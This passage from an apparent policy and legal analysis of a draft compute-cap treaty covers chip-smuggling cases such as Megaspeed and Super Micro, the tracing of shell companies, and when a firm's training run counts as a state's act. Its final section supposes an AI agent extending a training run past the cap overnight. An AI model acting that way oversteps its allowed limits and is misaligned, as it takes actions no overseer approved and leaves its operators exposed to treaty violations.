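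BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may restrict imports from them, require new chip licences or lower their standing in the export-control system, and it can blacklist the foreign companies and people involved. The threat resembles the EU's yellow card, but without the published criteria and formal talks. The rule's summary does not specify how much a government must know, or how long it must do nothing, before it counts as tolerating evasion.

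On 24 November, days after the US blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms, Malaysia's trade ministry announced a notice advising all data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The ministry said it would not let others use Malaysia to get around export controls. The speed of this response is good evidence that the US has leverage, but the notice covers only firms that Washington had already named, and a host state seriously looking for violations would also have to find some itself.

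Singapore may soon be better placed to do that. It has proposed licensing major data centres and cloud providers and requiring them to report incidents, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore proposes licensing regime for major data centres and cloud providers*. The stated aims include security and resilience, but the government could also use the licences to make operators record who uses their chips.

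### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

Unless it is on a ship, a data centre cannot leave when an inspector approaches, and it always stands on some state's territory. Hidden training therefore has no equivalent of the high seas, where only the flag state has authority. This puts the host state in a stronger position than most coastal states, which have to patrol vast areas of water.

A training run is easier to move abroad than a ship. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each and could be sent abroad in about nine minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A checkpoint, the saved state from which a developer can resume an unfinished run, might be twelve times as large and take about two hours. If the firm had chips ready in another country, it could stop training in state C in the morning and resume abroad that afternoon.

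Inspectors who arrived in state C the next day would find idle chips and perhaps some logs. The draft treaty would still cover the run, since its limits apply to a run's total size and to further training of an existing model. But no single host state could prove the run's full size. Home states and chip records therefore matter more for AI than a simple comparison with coastal states would suggest.

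Outsiders have more leverage over chip supply than over fishing boats, because most advanced chips depend on American technology, whereas many countries can build boats. American rules can therefore change what landlords do in Johor. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously, told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already contracted in South-east Asia might never appear because of the new rules. His figure is a guess, but investors are clearly taking the rules seriously.

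A fishing vessel, though, has to return to port repeatedly and needs a buyer for every catch, while chips work for years after delivery. A government that cuts off supply limits the next cluster but does little about the one already running. It can threaten the data centre's operator with the loss of future chips, which will matter to a large cloud company but perhaps not to a firm set up for a single run.

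Like a ship's registration, a firm's headquarters can be changed, which weakens the headquarters test. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Firms move for many legitimate reasons, but a test based only on the current address would encourage others to move to escape it. American regulators already combine tests in some cases. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, as well as those whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

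The American rule also serves American security policy rather than the enforcement of a shared cap. The data centre in state C would need a licence to serve the firm if state A were China, but the remote-access control would not apply if state A were the United States, however far the run exceeded the treaty's limit. A compute treaty could use the headquarters test, but would have to apply it to every member's companies.

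### States A, B and C

State C is the natural place to begin, because the draft treaty required it to find and register the cluster, and its officials could have entered the building at any time. Missing the cluster does not prove that C was careless, but C has to show what it did to find it.

State A has a duty only if the firm's work abroad counts as being "within its jurisdiction", a phrase the draft leaves undefined. The better reading is that the work does count, because A could regulate the firm wherever it operated, and the ITLOS opinion supports the view that two states can have duties over the same activity. A's lawyers would probably argue that it doesn't count, because the chips were in C and another company had bought them. But if that reading prevailed, any firm could avoid its home state's supervision by renting chips across the border.

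State B's part is narrower. The draft required B to give notice before the chips changed hands or left the country. If B gave accurate notice, it probably met this duty, and state C should have known that 2,000 H100-equivalents were on their way. If B gave no notice, investigators should find out whether the company lied to B or B had no system for detecting such a purchase.

If C never joined the treaty, it would owe the members nothing under it. A would then be the main state to hold responsible, along with B if B let the chips go to a country outside the treaty. If the firm moves its headquarters after the run, responsibility should still follow the links that existed during the run. Otherwise, a firm could shift the blame to another government by moving its headquarters on paper.

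All three states should investigate once they receive a credible report, because each holds evidence that the others lack. C can obtain the rental contract and the operator's logs, and A can question the firm's engineers and examine its accounts. B can open its file on the company that bought the chips. That file may show who paid for them, or it may contain only another company's name.

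## Tracing shell companies behind chip purchases

Suppose officials in state B open the file on the company that bought the 2,000 chips. It lists one director, a local accountant, and one shareholder, a holding company on an island that keeps ownership records private. The officials know the buyer's legal owner, the person or company whose name is on the shares. They still need to find the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the buyer.

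The accountant could be a nominee, someone who holds a position or shares on another person's behalf, usually for a fee. The island company is probably part of a layered holding, a chain of companies in which each owns the next. Both arrangements are legal and common. A company may use a nominee because the law requires a local resident on its board, and large corporate groups use layers to reduce tax or contain losses. But each foreign layer slows an investigation, because officials usually have to ask another government for the next owner's name.

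Someone can also control a buyer while owning only a minority of it. If a woman owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of a second, which owns 60% of the buyer, her share of the buyer is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. A rule that covers only owners of 25% or more could miss her, even though she controls the buyer because she can outvote the other owners at each level.

The buyer may be a shell company, with little or no business, or a front company, whose ordinary business conceals who it works for. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, models smuggling through both. Shell companies buy fairly small quantities of chips from resellers and send them on. Working cloud companies can order far more directly from chip or server makers and re-export only some of them. They are harder to expose because they can show inspectors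 a real data centre.

### Which records to compare

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company registers | Directors, shareholders, date of formation | Nominees fill the posts, and many registers accept what owners declare |
| Customs data | Who imported which goods, when, and at what value | Importers can misdescribe goods, and chips that cross two borders may appear twice |
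| Payments | Who supplied the money | Money can pass through several companies, and a customer's deposit can look like an owner's investment |
| Site visits | What stands in the building | The operator may have time to prepare |
| Chips delivered against chips installed | How many are unaccounted for | The two counts may cover different dates or sites |

Payments are often the best place to start, because a three-month-old company with no revenue needs someone else to fund a $60 million purchase of 2,000 chips. A delivery count can also reveal that chips are missing, even when investigators don't know who owns the buyer.

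### Who owned Megaspeed

An unusually large amount of public information exists about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026. It denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it when the blacklisting took effect.

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company that has ties to the Chinese state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. It split from 7Road in 2023, five months after Washington restricted chip exports. Thairath Online reports that 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, reportedly became the owner later. The Singapore register would therefore show a local company with a local shareholder,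 which doesn't establish who controls it.

If a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed, its chip purchases could have been illegal, because the US licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent applies even to deliveries outside China. Nvidia regarded Megaspeed as a non-Chinese company headquartered in Singapore, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*.

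Reporters traced Megaspeed's purchases as well as its ownership. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used trade records to show that the company's Malaysian subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company that the US government had already sanctioned for supplying China's military. Tom's Hardware names the seller as Aivres, a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The Times reporters also found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office one weekday. This is weak evidence that Megaspeed is a shell company, since a cloud company's staff may well work at its data centres.

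Details of Megaspeed's finances emerged in December 2026. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that company records reviewed by Reuters cover $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware, including $3.6 billion in deposits linked to a unit of Alibaba. Crypto News Navigator, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed leases capacity to Alibaba at many of its South-east Asian sites, and a customer may pay a deposit on capacity it intends to rent. The deposits therefore suggest who the chips were for, but they don't show that Alibaba owned Megaspeed or that any chips went to China.

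### The 50,000 missing chips

Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI), worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff visited the company's data centres and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, roughly 50,000 fewer than it had imported.

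The gap of 50,000 chips could have innocent explanations. Some chips may have been in warehouses or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and others may have been counted twice in the customs data when they crossed from Malaysia to Indonesia. Late deliveries could also explain part of the gap, but delay alone is a poor explanation. Crypto News Navigator reports that most of the chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell series had arrived more than six months earlier. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of those, while the customs data implied more than 68,000.

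Nvidia said it had done its due diligence and found no evidence of illegal diversion, which is weaker than accounting for every chip. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle whether chips were diverted if outsiders can compare its serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records, but a total from the company's own lawyers would convince few people.

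Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed then imported $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, so its own refusal to sell may not cut off a customer. A treaty would have to place duties on those resellers too.

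Another lead came from Chinese loan records, which list an Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet holding 72 of the company's newest chips, as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The Shanghai site reportedly has links to Megaspeed. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte says it shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, but nobody has confirmed how it reached China (Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026)). One rack can't explain a gap of 50,000 chips, and it may not have been Megaspeed's. But the case shows that loan records can help trace chips, because lenders want proof that their collateral exists.

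### What the missing chips could train

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, counts the 50,000 missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most of them seem to be Blackwells. At 40% utilisation, the time formula gives

10^25 / (111,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 228,000 seconds,

or about 2.6 days for the hypothetical run. The same chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours and perform 10^26 FLOP in 26 days.

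Those times assume that all the chips work together, which would take roughly 100 megawatts. A grid operator would notice that. If traders spread the chips among dozens of buyers, no single buyer could train anything so quickly.

A much smaller loss would still matter. Suppose 48,000 of the missing chips turn up in warehouses and only 2,000 are really gone. With the same mix of models, those 2,000 would equal about 4,400 H100s and could complete the hypothetical run in 66 days. An inspector who had traced all of Megaspeed's imports except those 2,000 chips, 1.5% of the total, would probably be satisfied but could have missed the entire violation.

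### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

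Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had earlier questioned Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025 and that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business.

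BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not state in its rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Such a risk is a reasonable basis for refusing to sell a firm more chips, but it would be a poor basis for ruling that the firm, let alone a government, had broken a treaty.

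### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors went further in March 2026, when they charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. In the indictment, prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1" and place it in South-east Asia. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

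The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and more broadly that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Their reasoning, that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many machines, resembles the Megaspeed count.

According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025. If each server held eight chips, as AI servers commonly do, the count covered nearly 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also cite a December 2025 recording that they say captures the broker Willy Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers the night before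 a Commerce Department inspection. Inspectors could detect both dummies and swapped stickers by switching the machines on and reading the serial numbers stored electronically in the chips.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026)). His agreement with prosecutors obliges him to testify if they ask. His plea is strong evidence about his own conduct but doesn't establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, Steven Chang, remains at large in Taiwan.

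The evidence for Company-1's identity is weaker. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who say it is a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. If they are right, the buyer had a public as well as a commercial role, but that doesn't show that any Thai official knew where the servers were going.

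### Other prosecutions

By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. News reports often don't distinguish between charges, guilty pleas and convictions. A charge is an accusation, a guilty plea is the defendant's admission, and a conviction is a court's finding after a plea or a trial.

| Case | What prosecutors describe | Legal step |
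|---|---|---|
| Houston | A US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a brand that doesn't exist; the company Hao Global exported chips illegally | Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Tampa | Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a deal, bought chips bound for China | Charges against four people in November 2025 |
| Los Angeles | Shipments left with valid-looking papers for Malaysia or Singapore, which then needed no licence | Charges against two people in August 2025 |
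| California | A technology company's owner helped smuggle more than $300 million of servers | Arrest |

The last row comes from Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. EconoTimes examined the first three cases, the Super Micro case and one more. It found guilty pleas and judgments, but also a decision that excluded key evidence. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers entered China.

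A simple check could have flagged most of the buyers in these cases. A property company with no sales has no obvious use for AI chips. The cloud companies are harder to screen, because they routinely buy thousands of chips for their business.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

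In the first, Epoch AI added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and traders advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

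The detection rate drives the first estimate. In simplified form,

total smuggled = alleged chips × share of the allegations that is true / detection rate.

Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reached China, and that between half and all of the Super Micro servers did. Using the midpoint of each range and subtracting a further 20% for reporting errors gives about 153,000 H100-equivalents.

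| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

These are the low, middle and high detection rates in Epoch AI's main text, although a note gives the upper end as 60%. Nobody has measured the true rate. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Investigators are thought to catch about a quarter of tax evasion cases and about a third of corporate fraud cases. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

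Two cases, Megaspeed and Super Micro, account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and neither has gone to trial. At a 25% detection rate, the simplified calculation gives about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and 790,000 if it diverted all 50,000.

Averaging the two methods narrows the final interval, but both rely heavily on investigative journalism, so they could share the same errors. CNAS earlier used a similar seller-based approach to estimate that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Large-scale smuggling looks very likely on this evidence, but the exact figure of 660,000 is much less certain.

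### Rules that make owners identify themselves

Investigators would have less to reconstruct if companies had to name their owners in advance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, sets the international standard. It expects governments to have accurate and current information on who ultimately owns or controls companies, through a register or an equally efficient mechanism. Countries may set an ownership threshold of up to 25%, but they must also look for people who control a company by other means. This second requirement should cover the woman with 22% in the earlier example.

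In 2022 the FATF reported that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were applying them effectively. The British Virgin Islands doesn't open its ownership register to the general public, and the EU's highest court struck down unrestricted public access to such registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. Police can still request the information, but the journalists who did much of the investigating of Megaspeed may not get it.

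The United States has moved away from disclosure. Its Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. The Treasury estimated that this reduced the number of companies covered from about 32 million to about 12,000. A firm like Janford Realtor, formed in Florida, no longer has to file.

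This gap affects chip sales because a seller who wants to know who owns a US-based customer has to ask the customer. CBS News found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-east Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

In September 2025, BIS issued an affiliates rule that extended the restrictions on blacklisted firms to any company at least 50% owned by such firms, directly or through other companies. Stakes were added together, so two blacklisted owners with 30% and 25% were enough. Before the rule, a blacklisted firm could avoid the restrictions by setting up an unlisted subsidiary. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026, after which the rule would return unless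 Washington extended the pause, so an investigator needs to check whether the rule was in force on the day of the sale.

Even when in force, the rule leaves gaps. A company that is 49% owned by a blacklisted firm falls below the threshold, though BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. A blacklisted firm may also control a company without owning shares, through a loan, a contract or a loyal nominee. The rule also doesn't cover companies whose owners aren't blacklisted. When BIS acted against Megaspeed, it named the company's affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand individually, which works only for affiliates BIS already knows about.

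### From smuggled chips to a hidden training run

These cases all concern American export controls, which restrict who may have a chip, whereas a compute cap would restrict how chips are used. A smuggled chip in a declared data centre might break no treaty rule, while a lawfully purchased one could be used in a forbidden run. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, a practice US law generally allowed at the time, but inspectors enforcing a cap would have to count them.

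The methods used to trace Megaspeed's chips would be more useful for verifying a treaty than the totals they produced. Reporters had to reconstruct the company's imports from customs data and leaked inventories. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could compare deliveries with installed chips more easily, because they would already have each state's register of large clusters and its notices of transfers. Two governments could compare their registers and ask about a gap within months.

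Governments would also have different duties under a compute treaty. China has no obligation to enforce American export controls, so it can tolerate an open market in restricted chips without breaking any promise to Washington. If it had joined a compute treaty, it would have to look for undeclared clusters on its own territory, and the same open market would be evidence that it had made little effort to do so.

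In the hypothetical case, B's officials should ask the island's government who owns the holding company and trace the $60 million at the same time. If both lead to the AI firm in state A, that would be good evidence that the firm arranged the purchase, and the company in B could no longer pass as an independent buyer. It wouldn't show that A's government was involved. But if the money came from a state investment fund or a defence ministry, investigators would have reason to ask whether the firm was acting for the state.

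## Testing whether a firm's conduct counts as the state's

Suppose investigators trace the $60 million to an investment fund that state A owns. A's government can reply that states invest in thousands of companies without running them. International law largely supports that reply, because it normally treats a private company's conduct as the company's own. Anyone who wants to hold A responsible for the training run itself, rather than for poor supervision, has to prove that an exception applies.

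The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the main exceptions. The commission is a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts treat the central ones as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

| Article | What investigators ask | If the answer is yes |
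|---|---|---|
| 4 | Is the firm an organ of the state? | Everything it does in that capacity is the state's act |
| 5 | Does the law give it governmental authority, and was it using that authority? | Its use of that authority is the state's act |
| 8 | Did the state instruct, direct or control the run? | The run is the state's act |
| 11 | Did the state later adopt the run as its own? | The run is the state's act, as far as the state adopted it |
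| 16 | Did a second state knowingly help the first? | The second state answers for its help |

These are default rules, and states can replace them by treaty, as they did for private activities in space. If a compute treaty has no attribution rule, the defaults apply.

### Is the firm part of the state?

An organ is a part of the state itself, such as a ministry, a court, the army or a city council. If a laboratory belonging to state A's defence ministry does the training, the run is A's act. This holds even if the laboratory's director ignored orders to stay under the cap, because under Article 7 a state is responsible for officials who exceed their authority while acting in an official capacity.

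A company is rarely a state organ, since domestic law makes it a separate legal person. But a state can't avoid responsibility for a body merely by withholding official status from it. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (*Application of Genocide Convention*, 2007), the International Court of Justice held that a group can be treated as a state organ, whatever its official status, if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is really just its instrument. The court called this exceptional. Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme presented as a civilian organisation, would be a natural candidate, unlike an AI firm with private investors, paying customers and managers who sometimes refuse government requests.

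Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but hold powers that normally belong to government. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for how it sells tickets or buys trains. Similarly, if A's law let the AI firm inspect other developers' data centres, A would be responsible for the inspections. It wouldn't be responsible on that basis for the firm's own training, which private companies do every day for ordinary customers.

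The case would be harder if a statute gave the firm the job of building the army's AI systems. Judges would then consider what powers the statute gives the firm, how and for what purpose it gives them, and how far the firm is accountable to the government for using them.

### Why owning the firm is not enough

State ownership is weak evidence that a firm's conduct counts as the state's, because it is so common. Rajavuori's *Between States and Firms* links its revival this century to bailouts after the financial crisis and during the pandemic, the expansion of state-owned national champions, and sovereign wealth funds that buy into private companies. If holding shares were enough, Norway would be responsible for the conduct of the thousands of companies around the world that its oil fund invests in.

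The commission's commentary to Article 8 starts from the general rule that a company is separate from its shareholders, including a state that founded it or owns all of it. Ownership matters if the state used it to bring about the conduct. The commentary cites a case in which Iran's national oil company seized a foreign firm's property. There was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure, so the seizure was not attributable to Iran on that basis.

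That case came from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up after the 1979 revolution. Rezaei and Fazaeli (2025) conclude that the tribunal consistently treated state ownership of a company as insufficient and required proof that the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction.

Arbitrators in investment disputes have drawn a similar line. In *EDF v. Romania* (2009), they attributed the conduct of two state-owned companies to Romania because the transport ministry had used its control over them to end a foreign investor's business at an airport. The investor lost on other grounds. In *Tulip v. Turkey* (2014), a state housing agency controlled most of the votes in a property company that cancelled a foreign developer's contract. The arbitrators found that the company had acted in its own commercial interest, so the cancellation wasn't Turkey's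 act.

According to a guide from the legal publisher Lexology, tribunals in such disputes often consider ownership and other features of the relationship between the company and the state. Investigators can use these features to decide where to look for instructions, but they still need proof that the state wanted the particular act.

A company's separate legal status doesn't protect a state that uses the company merely as a device for fraud or evasion. This exception could apply to the buyer in state B. If A's intelligence service created the buyer solely to hide the chip purchase, A could not escape responsibility by arguing that the buyer is a separate company.

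### How much control the state must have

Article 8 lists instructions, direction and control as alternatives, so any one of them is enough. Instructions are the simplest to understand, because an official tells the firm to train the model and the firm does it. Courts have disagreed mainly about control.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main rebel force. The United States had also supplied intelligence and worked closely with the rebels to plan some operations. Nicaragua argued that the United States should therefore be held responsible for killings and kidnappings by the contras.

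The judges held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in funding the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations didn't prove that Washington had directed the contras' crimes, because they could have committed them on their own initiative. The United States would have been responsible only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place.

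Two of the arguments in that case would probably come up again in a dispute over AI. Nicaragua pointed out that new American money had preceded every rebel offensive. The judges accepted that an offensive might have had to wait for the money, but not that this showed the United States had planned it. A committee of the US Congress had also described the threat to cut off aid as the only control Washington had over the rebels. The court accepted that the rebels' dependence on aid gave the United States potential control, but it wanted proof that the United States had used it. By the same reasoning, a grant that reaches an AI firm a month before a hidden run begins and the ministry's power to cancel that grant are both useful clues, but neither proves that the ministry directed the run.

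The court reached a different result on the 1984 mining of Nicaragua's harbours. It found that the US president had authorised a government agency to lay the mines, and that the people who laid them were paid by the agency or acting on its instructions, with American agents supervising. The mining was therefore an act of the United States. The judges had evidence of a decision about that specific operation, but lacked such evidence for the contras' crimes.

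The court applied the same test to the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro) had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial support and paid some of their officers' salaries. In *Application of Genocide Convention*, the judges held that this did not make the officers organs of Yugoslavia. They also found that the Bosnian Serb forces were not completely dependent on Yugoslavia, since the two leaderships had disagreed over strategy, and that Bosnia had not proved that Yugoslavia ordered the massacre or had effective control over it.

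Bosnia had also argued that because genocide consists of many separate acts, it calls for a broader test that considers the whole campaign. The court replied that the rules of attribution don't change with the nature of the violation unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. So a government that thinks hidden AI training is uniquely dangerous would still have to prove effective control of the training run.

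### Could "overall control" reach a company?

Eight years before that judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had chosen a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslim and Croat civilians. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf.

In 1999 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber held that "overall control" of those forces was enough. The state had to finance and equip them and also coordinate their military activity or help with its general planning, but it did not have to order particular crimes.

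The judges framed this test for organised armed groups because their members normally obey their commanders. A state that controls the commanders can therefore control the group without instructing each soldier. Individuals and loose crowds have no such chain of command, so for them the tribunal still required the state to have given specific instructions or publicly approved the conduct afterwards.

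Part of this reasoning would apply to companies, since they also have hierarchies. If a chief executive obeys a ministry, the engineers may do what the ministry wants without ever hearing from an official. But the state in *Tadić* was helping to plan a war, whereas many governments fund AI firms and agree research goals with them as ordinary industrial policy. If judges applied the overall control test to companies unchanged, a state could be responsible for almost anything a favoured firm did with its chips.

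The International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in 2007. One of its reasons was that the tribunal that introduced the test tried individuals and hadn't needed to decide when a state is responsible. A claim against A that relied on this test would therefore probably fail, however closely A's ministries worked with the firm.

### Does the strict test reward states for keeping their distance?

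Critics of the effective control test say it lets a state avoid responsibility for conduct it supports. A ministry can pay the firm, help it obtain chips and take care never to mention the training run. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh, who dissented in the Srebrenica case, thought the test unsuitable when the state and the group share a purpose. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), he argued that overall control was enough when they shared an ethnicity and the aim of committing international crimes. A government and its leading AI company can also share an aim, such as overtaking a foreign rival, and the company may then need no orders.

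The majority answered that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and that the overall control test stretches this principle too far. This objection matters in practice for AI, because under a looser test a government that supported ten firms might be held responsible for a violation by one of them that it neither wanted nor knew about. The government might respond by reducing its contact with all ten, and would then know even less about what they were training.

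Under the strict test, a state can still be responsible for its own role in a group's conduct, even if that conduct isn't attributed to it. The court held the United States responsible for arming and training the contras, and for giving them a manual that encouraged violations of the laws of war, though it didn't attribute the contras' own crimes to the United States. A government that advised a firm on how to deceive inspectors could likewise be responsible for giving that advice. In 2007 the judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, but by twelve to three that it had failed in its duty to prevent genocide.

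The critics are right, however, that the type of responsibility matters. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre because it hadn't proved that Serbia could have done so. Similarly, a state that keeps its distance from a hidden training run might be held responsible for poor supervision rather than for conducting the run, and face much lighter consequences as a result.

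Al-Khasawneh also objected to how the court handled evidence. He thought the judges should have sought access to the papers of Serbia's defence council, and that Serbia's refusal to disclose documents should at least have made them more willing to rely on other evidence. This criticism is easier to answer, because judges could follow his advice and still require effective control. Doing so would make it harder for a state to benefit from hiding proof.

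### When a state adopts the conduct afterwards

A state can also become responsible for conduct it originally had no part in. On 4 November 1979, militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that nobody had shown the militants were acting for Iran when they attacked. At that stage, Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, later congratulated the militants by telephone, but the judges held that this did not make the attack an act of the state.

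On 17 November, Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former Shah. Iran's authorities had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it for their own purposes, so the court held that the occupation and detention were acts of Iran from then on.

Article 11 accordingly requires a state to acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, in words or by its actions. In the embassy case, the militants were still holding the hostages when Khomeini issued his decree, whereas an AI training run may be over before any minister mentions it. That difference could matter, but the International Law Commission suggests in its commentary that adoption can apply retroactively if it is unequivocal and unqualified. A government would probably meet that standard if it declared the run a national project and accepted responsibility for how the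 firm had carried it out, but saying it was proud of the country's engineers would not be enough.

### When another state helps

Article 16 applies when one state helps another to violate international law. Suppose the run is legally A's own act, and officials in state C leave the data centre off the treaty's register at A's request. C is responsible for that help, though not for the run itself, if it knew what A was doing and had itself accepted the cap. Under the commentary, C must also have meant to facilitate the violation, but the article mentions only knowledge, and some lawyers dispute the stricter reading.

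If the firm acted alone, C's officials helped a company, not a state, so Article 16 doesn't cover their help with the run. C could still have broken its own promise not to permit such training. If C never joined the treaty, Article 16 doesn't apply no matter how much C knew, because the run would not have been unlawful if C had carried it out itself.

### When an AI system extends the run

Legal scholarship on AI and attribution has concentrated on military systems, but one problem it raises could also occur in training. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, manage its experiments. The agent has access to 2,000 chips and extends a permitted training run past the cap overnight, although no engineer decided to break the treaty.

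Some scholars argue that attribution depends on human conduct. If the person operating an AI system has no real influence over the outcome, these scholars look instead to the people who chose to deploy the system and set its limits. Others think AI poses no special difficulty for attribution, because a state is responsible for whatever its organs do in an official capacity, whether or not they use AI.

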